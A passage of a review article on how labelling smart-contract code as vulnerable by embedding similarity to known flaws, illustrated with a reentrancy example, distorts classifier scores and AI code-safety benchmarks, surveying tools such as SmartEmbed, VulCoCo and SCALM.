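# How labelling vulnerable code by similarity affects tests of AI code safety

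## Vulnerability labels and how code-safety tests use them

A vulnerability label records whether a piece of code in a dataset has a security flaw, and often which flaw. Researchers need thousands of these labels to build programs that detect flaws automatically, and more to test those programs. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of detection methods that need few labels, describes dependable labels as expensive, error-prone and unevenly spread across projects, languages and kinds of flaw.

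Similarity labelling is a shortcut in which a researcher starts from a few known vulnerable examples, called seeds, and marks other code as vulnerable if it looks enough like one of them. Some researchers label smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) this way. The method takes little effort, but a one-line edit can repair a flaw and leave the code looking almost the same, so the repaired code can be wrongly labelled vulnerable. Wrong labels distort the score of any detector that researchers test against them. They may also distort measurements of how often AI coding assistants write insecure code, since many of these rely on a detector to judge the assistant's output.

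### Smart contracts and the reentrancy flaw

A smart contract consists of code and data at a fixed address on a blockchain, usually Ethereum, and it can hold money. Developers write most smart contracts in a language called Solidity. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, nobody can delete a contract by default, and interactions with it are irreversible.

This makes repair awkward. The same site's *Smart contract security* explains that developers usually cannot change the code at an address once it is deployed, and that stolen funds are mostly unrecoverable. There are two partial remedies, both of which developers must build in beforehand. In the proxy pattern, users call a front contract that holds the data and forwards each call to a second contract containing the logic, so developers can later point the front contract at new logic. An emergency stop is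 a switch that blocks chosen functions. An upgrade may need approval from several parties, and the attack can continue while they decide.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody misuse a program, as opposed to a bug that merely makes it fail. The standard catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of weakness a number. The example used from here on is reentrancy, in which a contract makes an outside call before it has updated its own records. This function pays out a user's deposit:

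```
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balance[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

Suppose the contract holds 10 ether, of which the attacker deposited one. The second line of the body sends the attacker that one ether. If the recipient is itself a contract, the payment also hands over control, and the recipient's code runs before `withdraw` has finished. That code calls `withdraw` again. The balance still reads one ether, because the line that sets it to zero has not run yet, so the contract pays a second time, and so on until it is empty. The repair is to move one line:

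```
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balance[msg.sender];
    balance[msg.sender] = 0;
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
}
```

The Solidity documentation's *Security Considerations* recommends this order, which it calls Checks-Effects-Interactions. The flaw is old and well known but still causes losses. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in a security organisation's list of common contract flaws, describes how the trading platform GMX lost $42 million in July 2025 through a hole that an unaudited patch had opened in 2022. The attacker's second call can also enter a different function of the contract or pass through several contracts, in which case no single function contains the whole flaw.

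### Where labels come from

The most trusted labels come from experts who read the code, but this is slow. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 people spent 44 person-months on 1,199 audit reports (written reviews by security firms) to build a dataset named DAppSCAN. The work yielded 1,618 vulnerabilities, about 37 per person-month. Hand-made collections therefore tend to be small. The curated set that comes with *SmartBugs* (2020), a framework for running contract analysers, has 143 contracts and 208 tagged flaws. Experts also disagree, particularly about how to classify a flaw. *FORGE* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract that checks permission through `tx.origin`, the account that started a transaction. One standard files this under obsolete functions and another under improper access control.

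Static analysers look for flaws in code without running it, so they need only machine time. Because each tool makes mistakes, researchers often combine several by vote. *ScrawlD* (2022), a dataset of real Ethereum contracts, labels a location as vulnerable when a majority of the tools report the same flaw there. Voting removes errors peculiar to one tool, but it keeps errors that the tools share and discards flaws that only the best tool can find. *Vulnerable Smart Contract Function Locating Based on Multi-Relational Nested Graph Convolutional Network* (2023) also used a majority vote, and lists the resulting label errors among the threats to its findings. The individual tools are not very accurate either. When Chen and colleagues ran 13 tools on flaws taken from audit reports, about 9% of the alarms from Slither, a popular analyser, were correct by that measure, and it caught about 21% of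 the reported flaws.

Commits, the recorded changes in a project's history, supply labels in bulk. If a commit fixes a security flaw, the researcher labels the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe, which yields a fix pair. Because the developers have already identified the flaw, the labelling can mostly be scripted. *Direction for Detection*, a survey by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues of 87 influential papers on machine-learned flaw detection, describes two problems with this method. A security commit often changes functions unrelated to the flaw, and these are labelled vulnerable too. And if two commits repair the same function one after the other, the version in between is labelled safe after the first and vulnerable before the second. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, add that no source exists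 for safe labels, since nobody reports that a function is free of flaws. Reviewers who re-read samples from three commit-based datasets found between 20% and 71% of the labels wrong. One remedy is to check labels by hand. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) took the versions of contracts from before fixing commits and then had them checked manually.

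Researchers can also plant the bugs themselves. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (2020) presents SolidiFI, a program that injects known flaws into Solidity contracts, and uses it to count how many of them six static analysers miss. The labels for planted flaws are very reliable because the same program writes both the flaw and its label. However, planted flaws are less realistic. Croft and colleagues note that artificial examples follow a regular format, and that a detector trained on them mostly re-learns the patterns that generated them. The host contract may also contain other flaws that are not labelled.

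Language models have made it practical to mine audit reports without the 44 person-months. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3, an open model, to extract 27,497 findings, each with a CWE type, from 6,454 reports in 229.5 hours. In a hand-checked sample of 96, 91.7% of the extracted findings were correct, and the model had extracted 73.2% of the findings present. It missed some because reports presented code as images or marked results with icons. Models can also invent findings. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues, who mined reports from the auditing contest site Code4rena, discard any record whose wording overlaps less than 60% with the source text and have a model grade the rest. Neither check can reveal flaws that the auditors missed. Some of Slither's apparent false alarms in the figures above may be real flaws that either the auditors or the model left out.

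Labelling code by its similarity to seeds, a handful of trusted examples, takes the least work per label because a computer can compare the seeds with everything else. SmartEmbed, a tool for Solidity code, uses this method. It can mark safe code as vulnerable because it resembles a seed, and miss vulnerable code that does not. It can also detect only flaws that somebody has already found, which is why Croft and colleagues left similarity-based detectors out of their review.

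### How similar is similar?

To compare code by machine, researchers first turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar code gets nearby lists. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …))

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The similarity threshold is the score above which two pieces of code count as alike.

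The simplest embedding counts how often each word or symbol occurs. The two versions of `withdraw` contain the same lines in a different order, so their counts are identical. Their similarity is exactly 1, and no threshold can separate them. Trained embeddings usually take some account of order and would score the pair slightly below 1. How far below depends on the embedding, and there may be no threshold that catches lightly edited copies of the faulty function but excludes the repaired one.

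The literature on code clones, meaning copies and near-copies, has a vocabulary for this:

- Type I clones are identical, except perhaps for spacing and comments.
- Type II clones differ in names, as when a copy of `withdraw` says `shares` where the original has `balance`.
- Type III clones have lines added, removed or moved.
- Type IV clones do the same job with differently written code.

The repaired `withdraw` is a type III clone of the faulty one. A strict threshold that admits only types I and II will mostly exclude it, but will also miss edited copies of the faulty code. A loose threshold admits both the edited faulty copies and the repairs. Either threshold may miss type IV clones if the embedding mainly reflects how code is written.

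Even a type I match does not prove that a function is vulnerable. A copy of the faulty `withdraw` is harmless in a contract with a single depositor, since there is nobody else's money to take. Ristea and colleagues cite a manual review of datasets that label one function at a time. The review found that whether a function is vulnerable depends overwhelmingly on context outside it, such as the values other code passes in.

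### Scoring a detector

A code-safety classifier is any program or model that judges whether code is vulnerable. Its score comes from comparing its verdicts with the labels. Let TP be the number of items that it flags correctly, FP the number that it flags wrongly and FN the number of vulnerable items that it misses. Then

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are truly vulnerable
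- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly vulnerable items that it flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and 68 of the 87 papers that Ristea and colleagues surveyed report it.

For example, a test set might contain 100 functions, ten of which have the reentrancy flaw. Classifier A flags twelve functions, including eight of the faulty ones and four repaired functions that look like them. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its F1 is 73%. The definitions of these scores refer to functions that are "truly" vulnerable, but in practice the person calculating them has only the labels.

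### Three uses of a label

The first use of the labels is training. A classifier is trained until its predictions match the labels, including any that are wrong. Labels can also be included in the training text of a model that writes code. *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding* (2023) put labels in front of the vulnerable lines in 609 contracts and trained a code-completion model on them, so that the model would produce the label when it was about to write a vulnerable line.

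The second use is to score a classifier, as in the example above. A wrong label makes a good classifier's score too low or a bad one's too high.

The third use of the label is less direct. To measure how often an AI coding assistant writes insecure code, researchers give it programming tasks and use an oracle to decide whether each answer is secure. The oracle is often a classifier. For example, *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) runs Slither on contracts written by language models and records what it reports. The choice of oracle can affect the results more than the choice of assistant. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of one benchmark checked code from GitHub Copilot twice. The analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while people found it in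 73.84%. The 2026 study avoids this problem by running each program against an attack.

Checking a model's labels with a second tool gives some protection against errors, though agreement between the two can overstate how reliable the labels are. *SmartEval* (2026) uses a language model to audit contracts written by language models, and reports that when the auditor flags a category of flaw, Slither finds an issue in the same category 79.4% of the time. But Slither raised an average of 6.4 issues per contract before revision, so a fair amount of that agreement could be chance.

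One system can combine all three uses. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on labels derived largely from fixing commits, tested it on datasets of the same sort, and then used it to score the output of a code-writing model during training. The model receives two points of reward for code that the classifier passes and none for code that it flags. On PrimeVul, one of the test datasets, about half of the items that the classifier flagged were labelled vulnerable. A model trained with such a classifier will presumably lose reward for safe code fairly often. This training signal depends on the original labels just as a benchmark does.

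### How one wrong label travels

Suppose a researcher labels the 100 functions by similarity, with the faulty `withdraw` as the seed. All ten faulty functions and the four repaired ones score above the threshold, so fourteen functions are labelled vulnerable. Classifier A, which flagged eight faulty functions and the four repaired ones, appears to have raised no false alarms. Classifier B, which flags all ten faulty functions and no others, appears to have missed four.

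| | F1 against the truth | F1 against similarity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 73% | 92% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 83% |

Classifier A scores higher, despite being worse, because its mistakes match those of the labels. This is to be expected if A was trained on labels made in the same way. Its training data would have given the same label to the same lines in either order, so A would not have learned that the order matters. This is circular evaluation, in which the labels and the classifier rely on the same signal, so agreement between them is little evidence that either is correct.

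Mislabelling a seed causes more errors than mislabelling an ordinary function, because every function close enough to the seed receives the same label. If the researcher had mistaken the repaired `withdraw` for a faulty one and used it as the seed, every contract that follows the recommended order closely enough would have entered the dataset as vulnerable.

No benchmark of coding assistants appears to take its labels from embedding similarity, so the effect on assistants described here is inferred from how the parts work, not observed. If classifier A were the oracle, it would probably penalize an assistant for writing the repaired `withdraw`. It might well pass an assistant that wrote a reentrant function unlike any seed, such as one where the second call passes through another contract.

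## Method papers: labelling by embedding similarity and its reported accuracy

SmartEmbed looks for vulnerable Solidity code by embedding similarity alone. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding*, designed it to avoid writing a new detection rule for each new kind of flaw. A user adds one example to a database, and the tool searches for similar code. They tested it on 22,725 contracts, containing almost two million statements, downloaded by April 2018 from Etherscan, a site that publishes the source code of Ethereum contracts.

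SmartEmbed was used as a detector, and its matches were checked by hand. The unchecked matches are the same as the labels that similarity labelling would produce, so the results of the check give some idea of how often such labels are right.

### From a statement to 150 numbers

SmartEmbed searches for flaws one statement at a time. A parser turns each contract into a syntax tree, which records how statements nest inside blocks, blocks inside functions, and functions inside the contract. The tool then writes out each statement and its surroundings as a sequence of tokens (words and symbols). The sequence contains, in order, the chain of tree nodes above the statement, the statement itself, the signature of its function (the name, inputs and outputs) and the name of the contract.

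A normalising step removes differences that rarely matter. It replaces one-letter variable names with a single placeholder and constants with their type, so `r = 0` and `k = 7` look the same. It also drops inessential punctuation and splits compound names, so `addValue` contributes "add" and "value" as well as the full name.

FastText, an algorithm that learns the meaning of words from the words around them, then assigns each token a list of 150 numbers. It builds these lists from fragments of words, which lets it handle names that it has never seen. The embedding of a statement is the sum of the lists of its tokens. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, SmartEmbed calculates

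similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a* and |*a* − *b*| is the straight-line distance between the two. This is a different scale from cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are equally long, a SmartEmbed similarity of *s* corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 2(1 − *s*)², so 0.90 on SmartEmbed's scale is a cosine of 0.98, and 0.85 is about 0.955. Thresholds from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. SmartEmbed's measure also depends on length: if *b* points the same way as *a* but is twice as long, the cosine is 1 and the SmartEmbed similarity is only 0.67.

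SmartEmbed adds up the token lists, which discards their order, so it has the same problem with `withdraw` as a simple word count. The line that sends the money is the same in the faulty and the repaired contract, and so are its function signature, its contract name and the chain of tree nodes above it. Going by the published description, the line's embedding would be identical in both. Adding the function's other statements to the row would not help, because only their order differs. If the line from the faulty contract were a seed, SmartEmbed would flag the repaired contract at every threshold.

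### Seeds, thresholds and matches

Gao and colleagues collected 52 contracts with known flaws of ten kinds, including reentrancy, arithmetic overflow and honeypots (contracts that lure a would-be thief into sending money). They had no comprehensive list of the faulty lines, so they located the lines as best they could from research papers, web articles and community discussions. They used 63 faulty statements from 32 of the contracts as seeds and kept the other 20 for a separate test.

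Their server compared 63 seeds with every statement in the collection, about 122 million comparisons, in 53 seconds. Checking the results by hand took longer.

| Similarity threshold | Statements flagged | Confirmed by hand | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 116 | 116 | 100% |
| 0.96 | 437 | 437 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 582 | 572 | 98.3% |
| 0.93 | 875 | 858 | 98.0% |
| 0.91 | 1,107 | 1,052 | 95.0% |
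| 0.90 | 1,311 | 1,163 | 88.7% |

These averages don't show how quickly accuracy falls near the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.91 to 0.90 adds 204 statements, of which the reviewers confirmed 111, or 54%. The other 93 account for most of the 148 errors in the whole set. Someone labelling data this way could therefore remove most of the errors the reviewers found by checking only the matches just above the 0.90 threshold.

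### What counted as a correct match

The reviewers compared each flagged statement with the known bug and confirmed it if it was a clone of any type from I to IV. Type I and type II clones therefore passed almost automatically, and the reported precision for both is 100% (116 of 116 for type I and 989 of 989 for type II). These two types make up 95% of the confirmed matches. The reviewers rejected all 137 statements that were not clones.

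So the check mostly measures whether SmartEmbed finds clones of buggy statements, which is close to what it was built to do. It provides much less evidence about whether those clones are vulnerable. The reviewers did use some judgment, since they rejected 11 of the 69 type III and type IV clones.

SmartCheck, a static analyser for Solidity, gives a partial outside check. With its rules limited to the same kinds of flaw, it flagged 697 of the 1,163 confirmed statements. Gao and colleagues regard the other 466 as bugs that SmartCheck missed. Some surely are, because SmartCheck cannot effectively check for some flaws, such as honeypots, but others could be harmless copies. Trying to exploit a sample of the contracts would have helped to tell these apart, but the evaluation relied on reading the code.

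Recall over the whole collection is unknown because nobody knows how many of the two million statements are vulnerable. Results from an earlier version of the tool suggest how much such a search can miss. *SmartEmbed* (Gao, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2019) searched what appears to be the same collection with 37 seeds from 22 contracts. At a threshold of 0.95, 194 of its 202 matches were confirmed, a precision of 96%. A year later, a search with 63 seeds at the same threshold produced 572 confirmed matches. The earlier search had therefore found at most about a third of the vulnerable statements confirmed by the two searches together, which its precision could not show because precision doesn't measure missed statements. A dataset labelled with the smaller set of seeds would have marked several hundred of these statements as safe.

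### Why the surrounding code matters

Gao and colleagues tested how much the added context tokens contribute by removing them. The resulting version, BasicEmbed, compares only the tokens of the statement itself. It flagged 32,264 statements with a similarity of exactly 1.0, compared with 116 for SmartEmbed. BasicEmbed's exact matches were too many to check in full, so the researchers checked a sample of 246 and found that 13 (5.3%) were real bugs.

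Most of the excess came from a few very common lines. The worst was this one, from a contract named Rubixi:

```
owner = msg.sender;
```

This line makes whoever called the function the owner of the contract. At that time, Solidity treated a function with the same name as its contract as the constructor, which runs once, when somebody creates the contract. The line is normal in a constructor, but Rubixi's developers had renamed the contract from DynamicPyramid and forgotten to rename the constructor, so `DynamicPyramid` became an ordinary function that anybody could call to become the owner and withdraw the fees. BasicEmbed reported 10,679 matches for this seed, most of them false alarms.

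SmartEmbed avoids these false alarms because the row for the statement also contains the names `DynamicPyramid` and `Rubixi`. However, it compares the names as words and cannot check whether the function's name differs from the contract's, which is the actual flaw. It should find copies of Rubixi, but it would probably miss a contract called `Lottery` with a leftover constructor called `Raffle`.

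Under the published criteria for the manual check, a statement identical to a known bug counts as confirmed, but in the ablation the reviewers rejected 233 of 246 identical statements. They must have looked at the surrounding code, at least in this experiment. If they were equally careful with SmartEmbed's matches, the 88.7% is more trustworthy than the written criteria alone would imply.

### Repaired code

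Gao and colleagues also tested SmartEmbed on pairs of faulty contracts and their corrected versions. They searched the deployment histories of the creators of all 52 faulty contracts and found five corrected versions.

| Contract | Similarity of faulty and repaired statement | Flagged at 0.90 | Flagged at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CockMight | 0.883 | no | yes |
| BitcoinRed | 0.798 | no | no |
| FishOne | 0.733 | no | no |
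| WMCToken | 0.726 | no | no |
| XmanToken | 0.668 | no | no |

The paper's conclusion that SmartEmbed is very effective at telling fixes from bugs seems too strong for five pairs. Even if the pairs were a random sample of all repairs, zero errors in five would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence). One pair's similarity is also only 0.017 below the 0.90 threshold.

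The WMCToken pair also raises the question of how far the scores reflect the vulnerability itself. Its `batchTransfer` function sends the same number of tokens to several recipients, and multiplies that number by the number of recipients to get the total. If the total is too large, it overflows and wraps round to a small number, so the sender passes the balance check and the recipients get tokens that the sender never had. The repaired version uses a safe multiplication function, but the developers also changed the function signature, adding two conditions and a return value. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to both changes. A repair that kept the original signature would therefore have scored higher. By the same logic, a copy of the faulty function with a new signature would score lower, and might escape detection.

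Two of the five pairs concern overflow in batch transfers, and the other three involve a faulty token transfer, an owner with excessive powers and a reversed check. None repairs a reentrancy flaw. In all five, the repair can change the faulty statement itself, unlike in `withdraw`, and this is the easiest case for a method that compares statements.

### A test on whole contracts

Gao and colleagues could measure recall on the 20 contracts they had set aside, because they knew where the flaws were. They added 20 contracts that the security firm Zeppelin had audited and counted any alarm in those as false. The 40 contracts contain 2,857 statements, 45 of them faulty.

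| Similarity threshold | Faulty statements found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 27 of 45 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 36 of 45 | 8 | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.85 | 45 of 45 | 116 | 28% | 100% | 44% |

SmartCheck found 25 of the faulty statements and raised 278 false alarms, so SmartEmbed did much better at all three thresholds. But the results in the table are discouraging for labelling. At 0.95, all the positive labels are correct, but 40% of the faulty statements are labelled safe. At 0.85, every faulty statement gets a positive label, but nearly three quarters of the positive labels are wrong, and the repaired CockMight statement would also be labelled positive.

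The recall figures are probably optimistic, because some of the test contracts look like variants of the contracts the seeds came from. The seeds include statements from the contracts DAO, Ethraffle, CNYToken and TUPC, and the test set includes MICRODAO, Ethraffle_v4b, CNYTokenPlus and UpcToken. In both TUPC and UpcToken, the flaw is on line 261. Copying is extremely common on Ethereum, so this overlap is realistic, but the 80% recall at a threshold of 0.90 applies to flaws with a close variant in the database.

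The false alarm rate in the test is hard to extrapolate to the full collection. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, SmartEmbed flagged 4.1% of the clean statements, which would mean about 80,000 false alarms in the full collection. That estimate is probably too high, because the same calculation for 0.90 gives around 5,500 false alarms, while the actual search at 0.90 flagged only 1,311 statements, including correct flags. Clean statements in the test contracts may share more context with the seeds than the average statement does.

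Some Solidity developers who received SmartEmbed's reports doubted the whole approach. One objected that "you can't judge whether a contract is secure without understanding intent", since a pattern that is insecure in one contract can be correct in another that was designed to use it. The Rubixi problem also involved missing context, but here the missing context is the developer's intent, which no embedding of the code contains.

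### Comparing with past attacks

Most later systems still search by similarity, but they compare the code with something different or add a second check. In *DeFiScreener*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare it with functions that attackers have already exploited in decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts run services such as trading and lending. They argue that speed matters. In July 2023, attackers hit the FFIST project seven hours after a nearly identical attack on another project, Utopia. Both contracts contained the same faulty `_airdrop` function, so a search for copies right after the first attack could have given a warning.

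DeFiScreener uses a language model for code to produce its embeddings. It flags a function if its cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from a stored function is below 0.001. This limit is far stricter than SmartEmbed's, although the two systems' embeddings also differ. DeFiScreener also searches for chains of function calls that resemble the route of a past attack, and uses a language model to explain its findings to human auditors.

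DeFiScreener found 204 of 207 past attacks, a recall of 98.55%. But its library of patterns seems to have contained these same attacks, so the test largely measured whether the system could look them up. When Cao and colleagues made the limit ten times stricter, the system still found all 160 vulnerable functions in the single-function part of the test, as one would expect if each function was being matched to its own stored copy. The reported precision of 84.30% is also unusual, because it combines 204 correctly found *attacks* with 38 wrongly flagged *functions*. All 38 were harmless functions that resembled exploited ones, and loosening the limit to 0.01 raised their number to 136.

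In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed each target and its forks (projects that had copied its code) from the library, but left in an earlier attack of the same pattern. DeFiScreener fully identified the flaw in 14 of 17 cases. Two of the others failed because the available source code only declared the vulnerable function, with no body to compare. The 17 cases cover 15 projects, two of which appear twice. This is decent evidence that embeddings can find a flaw again in a separate project. But the researchers picked the pairs because both contracts shared a flaw, so the experiment cannot show how often DeFiScreener would flag a similar contract without the flaw.

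### Comparing with correct code

*Combining GPT and Code-Based Similarity Checking for Effective Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Zhang, 2024) presents SimilarGPT, a tool that compares code with functions it treats as correct rather than with known vulnerable code. These functions come from the 150 most used third-party Solidity packages. For each function under review, SimilarGPT retrieves the most similar library function, and a GPT model looks for differences that could be flaws. The tool checks each function before the functions that call it. Without this ordering, the model tended to label a function vulnerable because something it called *might* be.

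The motivating example is a flaw in a token contract from the Redacted Cartel project. Several rounds of manual auditing and testing with tools missed it, and a friendly hacker who reported it received around $560,000. The faulty function was very similar to one in OpenZeppelin, a standard library, and the difference is easy to see when the two are side by side.

This design uses high similarity only to ensure that two functions are close enough for their remaining differences to be meaningful, and no longer as evidence of a flaw. If the library had a correct version of `withdraw`, the faulty version would differ by its misplaced line, and the repaired one would match. The approach suits Solidity because much Solidity code is copied from libraries. It is less useful for code that a project wrote itself, and it inherits any flaw in the library functions, a particular risk because the collection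 includes many old versions of the packages.

### Comparing with both versions

VulCoCo, by Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, tackles the problem of repaired code most directly. It works on C, C++ and Java, where fixing commits provide plenty of fix pairs, and its database contains 9,539 of them. The search has three steps:

1. Find functions whose cosine similarity to a known vulnerable function is above a threshold.
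2. Discard a function if it is closer to the repaired version than to the vulnerable one.
3. Show a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) the vulnerable function, the repaired one and the candidate, and ask whether the candidate still has the flaw.

The second step addresses a weakness of every fixed threshold. An exact copy of a repaired function may be 0.98 similar to the vulnerable version, well above any practical threshold, but its similarity to the repaired version is 1, so VulCoCo drops it. The condition that the candidate be at least as close to the vulnerable version can be written compactly. If *c*, *v* and *f* are the embeddings of the candidate, the vulnerable function and the fixed function, all scaled to length 1, then VulCoCo keeps the candidate when

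*c* · (*v* − *f*) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Only the difference between the two versions matters. When the repair is small, *v* − *f* is small as well, and unrelated edits to the candidate, such as new variable names, can easily tip the sum one way or the other. And if an embedding ignores order, then for a repair like the one in `withdraw` the difference is zero and the step does nothing.

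Bui and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 fix pairs by generating five clones of each vulnerable and each fixed function, 1,000 in total. VulCoCo wrongly marked 15 clones of fixed functions as vulnerable, and in all of these cases the two original versions differed by only one or two lines. With the language model, the top-ranked result was correct for 94.85% of the vulnerable functions used as queries, compared with 85.57% without it. For the top five results, the figures were 68.25% and 63.09%. The published ablation doesn't remove the comparison with the fixed version on its own, so the contribution of that step is unclear.

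VulCoCo was much less accurate on real projects. It was run on ten open-source repositories with a threshold of 0.85, and two people checked the top results by hand. Of the functions that passed all three steps, 127 were vulnerable and 98 were not, a precision of 56%. The reported recall of 100% means only that none of the competing tools found a vulnerable clone that VulCoCo missed. FIRE, a competitor that also tracks how data flows through the function, found 17 clones with no false positives.

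One of the errors involved code for decompressing JPEG images. The original fix replaced one data type with another, which looks like routine tidying unless the reader knows how the two types are laid out in memory. The language model apparently didn't identify this as the flaw and instead flagged some array accesses in the candidate as unsafe. Bui and colleagues report that other errors followed the same pattern. After being told that one function is vulnerable, a language model seems rather prone to finding fault with a similar one.

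VulCoCo has still been useful. The researchers proposed 400 fixes to 284 projects. Maintainers merged 75 of them, and 15 of the flaws were listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Maintainers closed another 89, in most cases because the clone was genuine but the project never used the function. Such a report is a minor nuisance for a maintainer, but a dataset would label the same function "vulnerable" even though nobody can exploit it in that project.

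VulCoCo's precision of 56% is the most relevant figure for anyone considering labelling by similarity. The system used a modern embedding, thousands of fix pairs and a language model as a final judge, yet almost half of its positive results were wrong. SmartEmbed's figure is higher, at 88.7%, but its reviewers accepted clones of a known bug as bugs, while VulCoCo's reviewers had to decide whether each function still had the original vulnerability. The systems also differ in the languages they cover and the unit of code they compare, so the standard of checking is not the only reason for the gap.

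### From detecting to labelling

SmartEmbed, DeFiScreener, SimilarGPT and VulCoCo are detectors that give a developer or auditor a list of suspected vulnerabilities, and a wrong entry wastes a few minutes of that person's time. The same error does more harm in a dataset, where it can affect another classifier's training or score without anyone checking it again.

*VOLCANO* (Samreen and Alalfi, 2022) comes closest to producing labels from similarity alone. Samreen and Alalfi started with 222 contracts containing 282 confirmed flaws of eight types. They derived typical patterns for each type using NiCad, a clone detector that compares the text of code rather than embeddings. They then searched 49,969 contracts from Etherscan for functions that differed from a pattern by at most 30%. This produced 47,944 "vulnerability instances", almost one per contract. They describe no manual check of these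 matches. They offer a catalogue of the matches on request, and any classifier trained on it would be trained on similarity labels.

There are reasons to distrust these results. The repair to `withdraw` moves one of its six lines. Measured in lines, that is a 17% difference, well within the tolerance, so the search would mark the repaired function as vulnerable. The published pattern for integer overflow is also the same function as the one for reentrancy, and the patterns for "call to unknown" and "weak access modifiers" are identical to each other, so code that matches one pattern in either pair also matches the other.

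Samreen and Alalfi compare VOLCANO's totals with those of Slither and SmartCheck. VOLCANO and Slither report the same number of instances for four of the eight vulnerability types, including 10,764 cases of reentrancy. Tools that work so differently would rarely produce identical counts, and the paper does not explain the match. It would be unwise to treat it as independent confirmation, especially since Chen and colleagues found that most of Slither's alarms were wrong when checked against audit reports.

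*SCALM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the SCALM system, a detector like the others. It stores embeddings of flawed code from DAppSCAN, the dataset built from audit reports, retrieves the entries most similar to the code under review, and has a language model decide whether that code is flawed. *No More Hidden Pitfalls?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which goes beyond detection by adding new entries to its database. If no stored entry has a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a piece of code, the language model examines the code in three passes, one each for syntax, design and architecture. If it concludes that the code is flawed, the system assigns a category from a standard list of contract weaknesses and adds the code to the database. The published procedure has no step at which a person checks the new entry.

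This makes the database more complete over time, which helps because the method can only find code that resembles its seeds. But each false alarm from the language model can become a seed. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar code, because the system adds entries when it has no similar example to show the model. Suppose the model wrongly classifies an unusual but safe way of paying out deposits as reentrant. Whenever similar code comes up later, the system shows the model the mistaken entry as a known flaw. The model may still classify the new code correctly, since it assesses each case afresh, but VulCoCo's errors suggest that a model in this position often won't.

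The 0.90 similarity threshold determines what counts as unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues tested the retrieval step, the retrieved pieces of code had an average similarity of 0.904 to the query, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The system kept all of the results at a threshold of 0.85, 57% at 0.90, and less than 2% at 0.95. They take this as a sign that 0.90 is well calibrated. But the threshold is also near the middle of a very narrow distribution, so a small change in the code or the embedding model could determine whether a piece of code matches an old entry or becomes a candidate for a new one.

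Having a person approve new seeds would remove much of this risk. It would also take fairly little work, because there are far fewer seeds than matches. SmartEmbed's 63 seeds led to 1,311 matches.

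## Observations of deployed contracts: how often similar code shares a vulnerability

Most of the accuracy figures above come from people checking a detector's matches by hand. Another way to test similarity labelling is to scan many deployed contracts for flaws, find pairs that resemble each other, and count how often both contracts in a pair have the same flaw. *Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the counts needed for this. In its data, a contract that resembles a vulnerable one shares a type of flaw with it slightly more than half the time.

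### How much of Ethereum is copied

He et al. gathered 9.85 million contracts deployed between July 2015 and December 2018. After they removed the parts of the compiled code that do not affect how a contract runs, and the numbers and addresses written into the code, 78,611 distinct contracts remained, less than 1% of the total. Much of this duplication comes from mass production rather than copying between developers. Of the 2.1 million contracts that users created directly, 390,020 are copies of a single transfer wallet, and the ten most duplicated contracts account for 62%.

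Studies of source code give lower figures, which depend on the unit they compare. An early study classed 79.2% of contracts as clones. *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts on the Ethereum Platform* (2022) examined the same questions for 33,073 contracts, but compared functions instead of whole files. Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) give its clone ratio as 30.1% in *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*. Gao and colleagues left out clones by the same creator and still found a ratio of 51% at a threshold of 0.95. Shared standards explain part of this, since 68.3% of their contracts contained code for ERC-20, the standard interface for tokens.

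*An Empirical Study of Impact of Solidity Compiler Updates on Vulnerabilities* (2023) found that clones raised the measured rate of vulnerabilities in deployed contracts. In one group of flagged contracts, 23 were clones of the same contract.

### Fingerprints of bytecode

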